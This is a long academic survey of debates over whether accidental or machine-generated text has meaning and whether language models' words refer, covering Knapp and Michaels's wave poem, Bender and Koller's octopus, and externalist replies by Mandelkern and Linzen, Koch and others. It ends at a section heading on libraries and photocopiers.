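The misprint shows that a sentence can differ from what everyone involved intended, but somebody did intend to write a sentence there, and the joke depends on our knowing which one. Computer poetry of the time also depended on people, who had chosen the vocabulary and written the grammar. To find out whether words need intention to have meaning, philosophers and critics had to imagine accidents in which nobody meant to write anything. Two well-known examples from the early 1980s involve marks in sand.

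### The ant and the waves

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He expected most people to agree, on reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and was not trying to depict anybody. Resemblance cannot be what makes one thing represent another, because the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents the man without looking like him. Putnam thought that if the trail had happened to spell out the name, it wouldn't have represented Churchill either.

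A year later, in *Against Theory*, Knapp and Michaels (1982) used a poem as their example of accidental text. The two young American critics were arguing against colleagues who thought that criticism needed a theory of whether to look for the author's intention. They asked the reader to imagine walking along a beach and finding the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. The walker understands the words and sees that they rhyme without thinking about who wrote them, so the stanza seems to have a meaning whether or not anyone intended one. Then a wave washes up and, as it draws back, leaves the second stanza below the first.

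Now the walker needs an explanation. Perhaps the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost haunts the beach, or erosion and percolation made the marks by chance. Knapp and Michaels held that every possible explanation attributes the marks either to an agent or to chance. If the walker supposes that there is an agent, the poem means what that agent intended. If she puts the marks down to chance, they only look like words, and there is nothing to interpret.

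They concluded that she had assumed an author from the beginning. Because she never wondered who it was, she thought she was reading without one. Later in the story a small submarine surfaces offshore, and scientists in lab coats climb out, delighted that their experiment has worked. The walker changes her mind again and decides the lines are language.

From this they concluded that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". If so, a critic cannot choose between reading for the intention and reading for something else, and a theory that recommends either is pointless. By the same reasoning, they held that "there is no such thing as intentionless language", so in their view whether computers can speak depends only on whether computers can have intentions. The wave poem does not answer that question.

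### Are the marks words?

The literary scholar Toril Moi denied in 2017 that the walker faces any such choice. She argued that we immediately recognise the words in the sand as words, and even as a poem, and asked how we could turn them back into mere marks once we learn where they came from, except by "a willed forgetting". Siraganian (2021), in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, replied that by reading the lines at all, Moi has already treated them as intended, whatever she believes about the sea. One can admire the marks as a product of nature, or scan one's brain while looking at them, but Siraganian does not count either as reading.

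This reply makes reading depend on an assumption that the walker may no longer hold. After the second wave she could consistently say, "Nobody wrote this, and it's about a woman who has died." A defender of Knapp and Michaels would say she is describing what the lines would mean if somebody had written them. Even if that is so, she can do almost everything with the accidental poem that a student of Wordsworth does with the real one, though she cannot ask why the poet chose a particular word.

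Siraganian also quotes the critic Stanley Fish, who wrote in 2005 about a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved in it. Fish held that once you learn that erosion made the marks, you lose all interest in interpreting them, because you no longer believe they are a word. He is surely right that a hiker who learns this stops looking for an injured climber. But she might stop simply because she no longer has reason to think somebody is in danger. This explains her behaviour just as well, without assuming that the marks are not a word.

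People do not always lose interest in text that nobody meant. Around 2011 many Twitter users followed an account called @horse_ebooks, which seemed to be a broken advertising program that posted odd scraps of text, such as "Everything happens so much". Bajohr recounts that they were disappointed to learn that a group of artists had been writing the posts by hand. They had enjoyed finding sense in sentences they thought nobody meant.

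### Free speech without a speaker

Knapp and Michaels wrote in 1982 that the quarrel over intention had no practical stakes, a view they could reasonably have held until 2018. That year the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover gave the quarrel practical stakes with their book *Robotica*. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, should cover what computers produce, such as search results and the answers of voice assistants like Apple's Siri.

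Collins and Skover took their argument from the reader-response critics of the 1970s, who held that a text gets its meaning from the reader's experience. (Fish was a leading member of this school before he changed his mind.) "Meaning resides in the receiver of information," they wrote, so it does not matter that Siri has no intentions. In their version of the beach story, the walker finds a peace symbol in the sand at a time of political unrest, and it means the same to her whether a protester or the tide made it. They added that courts already protect advertising largely for its value to the people who see it, without asking much about the advertiser's state of mind.

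Siraganian has several objections. A peace symbol is an easier case than a poem, since it has no grammar and could plausibly form by chance. Collins and Skover describe the tide and the robot as "agents", but it makes no sense to call something an agent if it cannot intend or consent to anything. Their test would also protect too much. If a program printed random words from dead languages that nobody can read, its output would count as speech as long as the average person found the experience valuable. Lawyers discussing a speaker's intent usually mean something like a motive, whereas Knapp and Michaels meant whatever makes marks into language, so precedents that set motives aside do not affect their argument.

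These objections are good ones against the claim that receivers create meaning, but they are weaker against the legal proposal. A court could decide that people have a right to receive useful information, such as directions or search results, without deciding whether a machine has said anything. A search engine is also a poor example of speech without intention, because a company's engineers decided how it should rank the results. If there is a First Amendment claim here, the company may well have a better one than its software.

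### ChatGPT and the 2023 forum

Discussion of the wave poem revived after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, which had published the original essay, ran *Again Theory*, an online forum on language, meaning and intent, with contributions from Siraganian, Bajohr and others. The forum was partly a response to a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which had criticised language models for producing text without communicative intention.

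Twentieth-century theorists such as Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes held that language is a collective system that shapes what individuals can think and say. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) argued that the success of language models supported this view of meaning, because the models imitate large bodies of writing instead of individual minds. He found it ironic that scholars who had grown up on Foucault were siding with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper against an idea from their own disciplines. He added that this was no reason to welcome the models.

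Underwood also noticed that the wave poem fits poorly with the argument of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. "Stochastic Parrots" bases language on intention, as if the two were separate, while Knapp and Michaels hold that they are the same thing. He qualified his own thesis too. If the author really didn't matter, it would have been enough to train a model to continue any text, but developers found that models work better when they learn to tell their own words from those of the person they are talking to.

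The success of language models is good evidence that patterns in what people write contain far more than many researchers expected, but it is weaker evidence about what meaning is. Someone who thinks that only intended marks are language can accept all of Underwood's facts and say that the programs have become extremely good at producing likenesses of language. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, thought that Knapp and Michaels's position allows one to say only that ChatGPT's texts are not really texts, and that people who take them to mean something are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant one. Katz therefore found their essay a limiting starting point.

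Katz, who teaches writing, also raises a difficulty about human authors. A student writing an essay may mainly intend to get a good grade by sounding academic. Her teacher may understand better than she does why the essay turned out as it did, and she may not recognise the teacher's reading as anything she intended. If a text means what its author intended, it is unclear which of her intentions counts.

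Michaels was still defending the argument in December 2025. In *What if?*, a reply to him, Bewes complains that "intention" has grown to include nearly everything. One supporter of the view counts a work's own internal purposefulness as intention, even if it was never an event in the artist's mind. Bewes accepts intentions of this kind, but doubts that there is much left to argue about. He prefers to say that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. His example is Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which finds the history of African Americans in the fiction of Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended.

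### What readers expect

Bajohr's 2024 essay argues that readers have always assumed an unfamiliar text comes from a human being who wants to say something. He calls this the standard expectation, and thinks it became visible only when computers offered an alternative. In December 1960, Lutz published a second computer poem, this time using Christmas vocabulary, in a German youth magazine. He signed it "electronus" without explanation. One reader complained about modern poets. Another didn't understand the poem but liked it anyway: "One has the impression that there is something behind it." Only one reader worked out that a computer had composed it.

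Bajohr predicts that as machine-written text becomes more common, doubt will replace this expectation, and people will first ask whether a machine wrote a text. He doesn't think they can live with that doubt forever. No test or certificate can remove it completely, and he suggests that readers may eventually stop caring and attend only to what the text says. He calls such reading "post-artificial". It will come first to texts that nobody reads for their author, such as brochures and weather forecasts, and last, if at all, to literature. In a later essay, *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) urges scholars to study the style of these texts, because readers encounter the surface of the writing and not the machinery that produced it.

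He admits much of this is speculation. It is also a prediction about what readers will assume, and it could come true whichever account of meaning is right. A reader who does not care about origins is in the position of the walker who has seen only the first stanza. Knapp and Michaels would say she is assuming an author without noticing. Origins would still matter for love letters, because whether "I have missed you" is true depends on who is writing.

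### Interpreting a novel that nobody wrote

If authorless text has a meaning, something must make some interpretations of it better than others. *Texts Without Authors*, a philosophical manuscript, reviews the leading theories of what fixes the meaning of a literary work and examines which of them work for a story generated by a language model.

| Theory | What fixes the meaning | If there is no author |
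|---|---|---|
| Extreme actual intentionalism | The author's intention, even against the conventions of the language | Nothing fixes it |
| Modest actual intentionalism | The author's intention, where the words can bear it | One version makes the text meaningless, another falls back on convention |
| Conventionalism | The conventions of the language | The theory still works |
| Actual author hypothetical intentionalism | Informed readers' best guess at what the real author intended | There is nobody to guess about |
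| Postulated author hypothetical intentionalism | Their best guess at what an ideal author would have intended | The theory still works |

The manuscript argues for the postulated author because a work can be about something that none of its sentences mentions, while conventions only help us work out what each sentence says. The manuscript's main example is *Death of an Author*, a detective novella that Stephen Marche produced almost entirely with programs like ChatGPT. The plot concerns an AI company and a murdered novelist, and how the book was made is part of its point. Readers can work this out by asking what a skilled author would have been doing in writing such a book.

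They could also ask Marche. He chose to make a book about AI with AI and presumably intended the irony, so it is a weak example of meaning that no real person intended. A better test would be an unedited story generated from a three-word prompt. It would probably have a plot and perhaps a moral. Imagining an ideal author seems a reasonable way to look for them, though readers might disagree about how clever to make that author.

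The manuscript also separates texts from things that only look like texts. If the wind arranges rocks so that they spell a verse of Shakespeare, they are not a text, but they become one if an artist photographs them and exhibits them as a poem. On this view, language-model writing also becomes a text when a curator chooses it. This suits books of computer poetry, but it oddly implies that a chatbot's answer about train times only looks like a text until its reader shows it to someone.

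### Is a language model like the sea?

The walker on the beach can attribute the poem either to an agent who intends something or to a natural accident. Knapp and Michaels describe the accident as the effect of a mechanical process, but a process can be mechanical without its results being accidental. If a wave left a stanza of Wordsworth, that would be astonishing, and the next wave would leave ripples. A language model that writes an intelligible sentence will almost certainly write another, because its training repeatedly adjusted it to match what people write. If those people had written in Portuguese, it would write in Portuguese.

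The real case therefore lacks the accident on which the thought experiment largely depends. It is natural to say that the waves' marks only seem to resemble words, because the resemblance is pure luck. A language model's output resembles words because the model was trained on meaningful sentences. Some philosophers add that this history allows the model's words to refer to things.

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *One Hundred Thousand Billion Poems* (1961), which Wardrip-Fruin compares with Strachey's letters, falls between human-written and computer-generated text. It consists of ten sonnets on pages cut into strips, with one line on each strip. A reader can choose each line of a poem from any of the ten sonnets, which gives 10¹⁴ possible poems. Queneau wrote the 140 lines so that every combination rhymes and is grammatical, but he can have read only a tiny fraction of them. One reader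 turned the strips and made a combination in which the horses of the Elgin marbles seize Al Capone's fingerprints. Nobody had thought of that before, but it would be perverse to deny that the combination means what it appears to mean.

In Queneau's book, a person wrote whole lines and planned how they would fit together. Strachey supplied only single words and two patterns, and his letters barely make sense. The developers of a language model supply neither words nor patterns, but its sentences fit together far better than Strachey's because the model draws on the choices of millions of writers who were not thinking of it. The standard account, that the meaning comes from the designers, explains less with each case, even as the text becomes easier to read.

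Siraganian or Michaels could answer that none of these writers intended this particular sentence. That is true, and it matters to whether anybody has told us anything. But how much it matters to the sentence's meaning depends on what counts as an intention. The scientists in the submarine chose a poem and sent it to the beach. The developers of a chatbot do not choose its sentences, but they do intend people to read them as ordinary English. If a general intention like this is enough, chatbot output has meaning, as the submarine's poem does. If the intention has to concern the particular sentence, the output only resembles language, like the marks left by the waves, and someone who bakes an edible cake from a chatbot's recipe has followed something that only looked like instructions.

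Some scholars take positions in between. Bajohr (2023) credits language models with "dumb meaning", which is less than full meaning but far more than an arrangement of symbols. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the way these models calculate meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world from human language, even though the two can look alike. Both views are compatible with the sea being a poor comparison for language models.

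Bajohr's 2024 essay gives the example of the writer John Seabrook, who was emailing his son and meant to write "I am pleased that". When he reached the "p", Gmail's Smart Compose, which predicts how a sentence will continue, suggested "proud of you". Seabrook felt that the machine had been more thoughtful than he was. Bajohr comments that it had not been thinking of his son at all, and that it suggested the phrase because so many other people had written such things in their emails. If Seabrook had accepted it, his son would have read a phrase that his father sent him and that many other people had already used and meant.

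## 2020 to 2024: can a model trained only on text use words that refer?

People mostly ask chatbots about particular things, and the answers depend on the outside world more than a birthday greeting does. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true only because "Madrid" stands for a certain city. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it stands for "reference". People learn many words in the presence of the things they name, but most language models in 2020 had learned from text alone, so it was not obvious that their words stood for anything.

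In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however much text it processes. They were objecting to colleagues and journalists who described the models of the time as understanding English.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intentions. M contains each pair (e, i) for which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intention i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intention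 of getting somebody to open a window, and a listener understands the words if she can work out that intention from them.

They also defined a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and their conventional meanings. A conventional meaning is what an expression contributes in every context, so it is narrower than sentence meaning, which also includes what the context supplies. A listener works out the conventional meaning, then uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to guess the intention. She needs both steps to understand "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where a China trip is a person who has recently been to China.

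A model trained only on text sees expressions without the intentions or conventional meanings that go with them. Bender and Koller concluded that it can't learn how expressions relate to either, however much text it is trained on. They borrowed a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

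They also gave two examples. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java programs that people have shared online, without ever being shown what a program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admitted that these tests are ridiculous, but argued that the tests are unfair only because the training left out something that anyone who knows the language knows.

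### The octopus

Their best-known example concerns two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus who cannot visit the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and he gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

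As long as they exchange small talk, O may well go undetected. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O says the same, and A may be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

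In their view, the conversation seems to go well only because A finds a meaning for O's words. People who write English usually want to communicate something, so she assumes that O does too.

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors applied this to anyone who reads a language model's output. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to probabilities, without having anything to communicate. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, they wrote that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's comprehension is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Readers supply the coherence because they cannot help interpreting sentences in a language they know.

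Readers contribute a great deal when they interpret AI-generated text, but they do the same when a friend writes to them. On the 2020 account, a listener must always reconstruct what a speaker intended. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, are sceptics too, but they point out that a text message and an accidental trail in the sand give the reader's mind the same kind of data. The reader's contribution therefore cannot show which of the two has a meaning.

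### What later models could do

Parts of the octopus story are now out of date. Bender and Koller expected that a system trained only on form would eventually give itself away, because people constantly have new things to say and they thought the system would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Today's chatbots have not memorised infinitely many pairs, yet they can give A sensible advice about bears, work out what an unfamiliar Java program will print, and count the dogs in a photograph. Stone and Stojnić recount that in 2025 the newspaper columnist Ezra Klein gave GPT-5 his children's details and two awkward dates, and it suggested almost a dozen camps, all of them real. His children enrolled in one.

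Some of these successes do not count against the original claim, because the systems have learned from more than form. Developers now also train models on images and on people's ratings of their replies. Bender and Koller had allowed that photographs paired with text could teach a model something about meaning. They made a similar concession about Java, since shared code often includes tests that give the expected output for a given input. The bear example is harder for them to defend, because O had listened to only two people chatting, whereas a language model has processed what thousands of people have written about bears, including much of the advice A needed.

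But even a model that never failed would not refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because their conclusion rests on the definition they started from, and anyone who wants to reject it has to dispute that definition. They discuss Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect and still denied that the man understood them. Bender and Koller argued similarly that if a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately between them, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Researchers have long been divided. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers who answered a 2022 survey on natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language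 in some non-trivial sense.

Failing the tests would not prove much about reference either. Someone who has never seen a coconut could not pick one out of a pile of fruit, but she can still ask what coconuts taste like, and her question is about coconuts.

### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) used such cases in their reply, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They drew on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on causes and community use outside the user's head. In their main example, Luke is taking a logic class and has never heard of Peano. He reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

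The text is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But it is still about Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician, so Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. This is surprising, because the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text would be true. Luke can talk about Peano because he got the name from people who had got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody, because no such chain would connect their marks to Peano.

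The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had developed this view in the 1970s. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. Still, if someone like him points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong, because he defers to people who know about trees. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers contain another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because each community had always used it for the stuff around it.

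Now suppose that a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and generates "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a word's shape does not determine what it refers to, but they deny that models receive only shapes. The word "Peano" in the training text has a history of use that connects it with Peano, whether or not the model can find out about that history, which Luke doesn't know either.

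This need not contradict the 2020 argument. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words do relate to it. A model's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model could never identify one. The same would be true of the octopus, which got the word from two people who used it for coconuts.

On this view, whether a language model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses. Chatbots take part in conversation in much the usual way, which is some evidence that they belong. One reason for doubt that Mandelkern and Linzen consider is that members may have to make roughly the same inferences as one another, for example that an elm is a tree. But these inferences rest on connections between words, which language models are good at.

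A member may also have to intend to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to go along with other speakers might be enough. The intention can't require the right beliefs about Peano, since Luke lacks them, or explicit thought about linguistic communities, since small children refer to things without it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have such an intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

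Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. He knows the world only through a screen that displays text and sends messages directly from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world makes reference impossible. It is less helpful against the doubt about intentions, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and a sceptic can say that he manages to refer because he has a mind.

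### Reference without the intention

Some externalists have tried to explain reference without appealing to intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that theories of reference need adapting for machines because they are too closely modelled on humans. They drew on Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) quotes their version, in which a system can denote an object if that object is "the dominant causal source of a set of information given as input" in training. The information can be mistaken, so if most of what a model learned under the name "Peano" came ultimately from Peano's life and work, its "Peano" refers to him on this view, even if some of it describes Gödel.

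Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, stays closer to Kripke's account, in which somebody first names a thing, as parents name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Koch's version of Luke is Martha, who has lived for years among an isolated people in the South Pacific. The first thing she hears about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's remark that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive, and her questions are about him.

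Kripke thought that a person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. This condition is a problem for Koch, who assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no intentions. He responds by separating learning a name from using it later. We usually say "Obama" automatically, with no particular intention about the name, and Koch holds that it keeps its reference as long as we don't decide to use it differently. A model without intentions cannot make that decision, so it meets the condition for later uses.

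Koch accepts that when a new user learns a word, something must tie their use of it to existing use. In people, it is the intention to follow others. In a language model, he argues, it is the way engineers built the system, since training makes the model use words as the texts do. Kripke wanted to exclude people who deliberately depart from common usage, and Koch thinks that building a system that cannot do so serves the same purpose.

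### Green's criticism

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green agrees that a chatbot's names refer but thinks that Koch argues for it badly. Green disputes the claim that a speaker can refer without intending to. If a woman used Obama's name several times and then told us that she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had been talking about the former president. Yet she meets Koch's condition for later uses of a name, because she never intended to use it differently. Green suggests that speakers do need an intention to refer, but that it can be as implicit as the intentions behind walking and eating.

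Green also objects to Koch's statement that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Some of those texts record people describing a red beach ball as they look at it, apologising, or giving a warning. On Koch's own assumptions, a model can do none of these things. Koch might answer that he needs only sameness of reference, and that someone who has never apologised can still use "Obama" to refer to Obama. Green allows that a weaker claim, such as "largely the same way", might save the argument, but he thinks a simpler argument is available.

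Green's argument draws on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished several things that people do when they speak. The least demanding is the phatic act, which is to produce words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and following a certain grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, provided he treated its first word as a noun and its second as a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and it could be true. If dust settled by chance in the shape of the same letters, Green says there would be no words there, because grammar would have played no part. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their ordinary meaning and reference.

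This covers words like "not" and "perhaps", which Koch's theory of names does not. It also exposes a slip in the 2021 paper. A text can have a sentence meaning without a communicative intention behind it, so showing that there is no intention does not show that the text is meaningless. But Green's argument may assume too much. Austin defined the phatic act as producing words that already belong to a vocabulary, and the sceptic disputes whether a model's output does. Sensitivity to grammar explains why "Mbwa" functions as a noun, but to explain why it refers to dogs and not to cats, Green needs the history of Swahili, much as Koch does.

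### The designers' part

On the standard account of older programs, the designers link words to things, for example by deciding that "Leeds" in a weather report stands for Leeds. Stone and Stojnić explain why this account does not apply to chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it told her to "send over those pieces". "Those pieces" would naturally refer to her essays. But no engineer had heard of her essays, decided that the program should mention them, or chosen these words to do so.

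The designers may still contribute in a more general way. They want the model to use names as other people do, and Koch's argument relies on their having built it to do so. This general intention is like the executive's standing order to send a card to anyone who falls ill. It might be enough to connect a model's "Peano" with the mathematician, because the designers defer to past writers on who Peano is. But it can't determine which person a name refers to when past writers used it for two people.

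### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke gave an example to show why borrowing a name requires an intention. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, a chain of speakers links your use of the name to the emperor, but you are not talking about him, so a causal link is not enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to defer to the people she got the name from. They point out that externalism alone does not show that she could do without this intention, because Kripke was an externalist too.

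They agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that the intention can be implicit. In their version of the Peano story, a woman called Lucy defers to the web page where she found the name simply because reading it gave her a concept of Peano, and this concept explains when she uses the word. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They argue that a language model has no such concepts. It operates on numerical codes for fragments of text, and engineers use the same design for images and proteins. The calculation would be the same if the numbers stood for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

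Nothing in the arithmetic labels the numbers as English, but nerve cells also carry similar signals whether they are processing speech or something else, and nobody concludes from this that Lucy has no concepts. A better test would be whether something inside the model functions like her two concepts, by distinguishing the mathematician from the aardvark. The computer scientist Elle Pavlick has similarly argued that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' internal representations as well as by thought experiment.

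Stone and Stojnić deny that the aardvark example shows any need for an intention. In their view, the owner has coined a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's name, rather than changed what the old word refers to. The new word's history begins with her pet. Their evidence is that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot mean that the emperor lost and the aardvark is dirty, as it should if one name could refer to both at once.

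If this is right, a speaker can preserve a word's reference without intending to. Anyone who produces an existing word gets its reference with it, and anyone who coins a new word starts another chain. This doesn't explain what determines which word a speaker has produced, and Kripke's followers could reply that the speaker's intention does. Stone and Stojnić think it depends on which item in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced the sound. They made their wider case against intentions in 2026, in a separate dispute over whether words need a speaker's intention to mean anything.

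When a chatbot says that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, there is no reason to suspect that "Napoleon" is a new word, such as a pet's name. Like Martha, the chatbot got the name from people who were talking about the emperor. If someone asks it what to call an aardvark and it suggests "Napoleon", the new word begins when the owner adopts the suggestion. Chatbots also make up names. Lawyers have got into trouble for filing documents that cited court cases invented by chatbots. No chain leads back from such a citation to a case, so on an externalist view it refers to nothing.

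### Which Muhammad?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the rule about the dominant causal source. Millions of men are called Muhammad, but a model has only one numerical code for the name. Either the name has no dominant source in the training text, and so refers to nobody, or its dominant source is somebody famous. If that is the boxer Muhammad Ali, a bank's chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about Ali.

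This is a serious problem for the rule as they quote it, because that rule depends only on training. The problem is less serious for an externalist who also considers the conversation. Koch notes that if a user mentions a name and the chatbot repeats it, the chatbot can take over the name's reference from the user, though only for that conversation. At the bank, the name would come from the customer's message or from the record the bank's software looked up. That record exists because of this customer, so the chain leads back to him.

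The objection also overstates how uniformly models treat a name. Each fragment of text starts with a single code, which the network then adjusts according to the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić explain that two occurrences of the same word therefore get different representations, and that training pushes apart those that call for different continuations. A model will represent "Muhammad" differently near "heavyweight title" than near "overdraft".

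Sometimes there may be no answer to which person or thing a name in a model's output refers to. Green's example is "Aristotle", the name of both the ancient philosopher and the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. In a sentence about the four causes, the name presumably refers to the philosopher, and in one about Jackie Onassis, to her husband. When the context does not settle it, Green accepts that the output may be ambiguous, as people's remarks occasionally are. But a person who says "Aristotle" usually has one of the two men in mind and can be asked which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise this into an argument that ambiguous words have no meaning without a speaker's intention, which belongs with the later dispute.

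They also point out that every effect has causes but few effects represent them. Mud on a shoe comes from a field without referring to it. An externalist therefore has to explain what is special about the causal link between a model's "Peano" and Peano. The best available answer is Koch's, that developers trained the model to continue a practice of using names, which mud doesn't do. The model uses "Peano" in sentences about the mathematician because people did. On this account, the model's ability to refer still depends on its designers and on the millions of people who wrote the training text, but Luke's ability to talk about Peano also depends on other people.

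### Names and other words

Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist argument for proper names, and see a practical reason to want it to be true. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could not call any of its statements false, and readers could check them only against each other's interpretations. But they think the argument covers few words. It is unclear what "democracy" or "love" could be traced back to, other than the concepts in people's minds. "Here" normally refers to where the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location.

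This dispute rests on a disagreement about reference itself. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who think meaning depends on what goes on inside a speaker's mind. They follow the British philosopher Peter Strawson in holding that people refer to things and words do not. On this view, Luke refers to Peano by sending the text, and the text on its own refers to nothing. They ask whether it would matter philosophically if a model became just as fluent after training only on ants' trails that happened to spell English sentences, and they consider the answer obvious.

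An externalist can agree that this model's word "Peano" would not refer to Peano, and can claim the example as support, because nobody in the model's past ever used the word for him. Ordinary training text, however, came from people who did refer to things, even on Strawson's view. The two sides therefore disagree about whether words still refer when a model trained on that text produces them. Photocopied words still refer, and from 2024 to 2026 philosophers debated how far a language model resembles a photocopier.

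### Meaning without reference

Words like "democracy" suggest another reply to the octopus argument. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject its assumption that reference determines meaning. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic reason for separating the two. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, and people had to discover that they were the same thing. We also learn what prime numbers and quarks are without looking at them.

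Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role among other concepts. To know what "prime number" means is mostly to know how it relates to concepts such as division and whole numbers. Text is full of such relations. In 2013 the computer scientist Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues found that a small network had learned, from raw text alone, to represent words as points in a space where "king" lay in roughly the same direction from "queen" as "man" did from "woman". If meaning consists in relations like these, a model can have some of it without any contact with the world. Piantadosi and Hill add that we can find out whether a model does only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its design or training data.

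Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by testing the theory on "and", the word for which it looks strongest. "And" refers to nothing, and a logic textbook gives its role in two rules. From A and B together, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. They grant that a language model follows both rules. But an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output voltage is high only when both its input voltages are high, has the same structure. Nobody thinks that the gate means "and", because high and low voltages need not stand for truth and falsehood. If high voltage stands for falsehood instead, the same gate computes "or", since its output is then false only when both inputs are false. The structure is a case of "and" only if its inputs are already statements that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's sentences are.

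This last step depends on their earlier argument that a model's words have no meaning. If externalists are right that the names in "Peano was Italian" and "Gödel was Austrian" refer, then those sentences are true or false, and a model that joins them with "and" has done what the rules describe. The objection would then work only against someone who tried to get all meaning from structure. A language is also a far richer structure than a gate, so its thousands of interlocking words are harder to reinterpret than two voltages.

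Even so, Twin Earth shows that internal relations, however rich, cannot fully determine what a model's words refer to. Suppose that people there, before they knew any chemistry, had written exactly the same books as people here. A model trained on their books would have the same internal relations as one trained on ours, but its "water" ought to refer to XYZ rather than H2O. Those relations might account for the meaning of its "and" and for much of what it can infer about water, but they could not explain which liquid it was writing about, because that depends on whose books it was trained on.

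## 2024 to 2026: comparing language models with libraries and photocopiers

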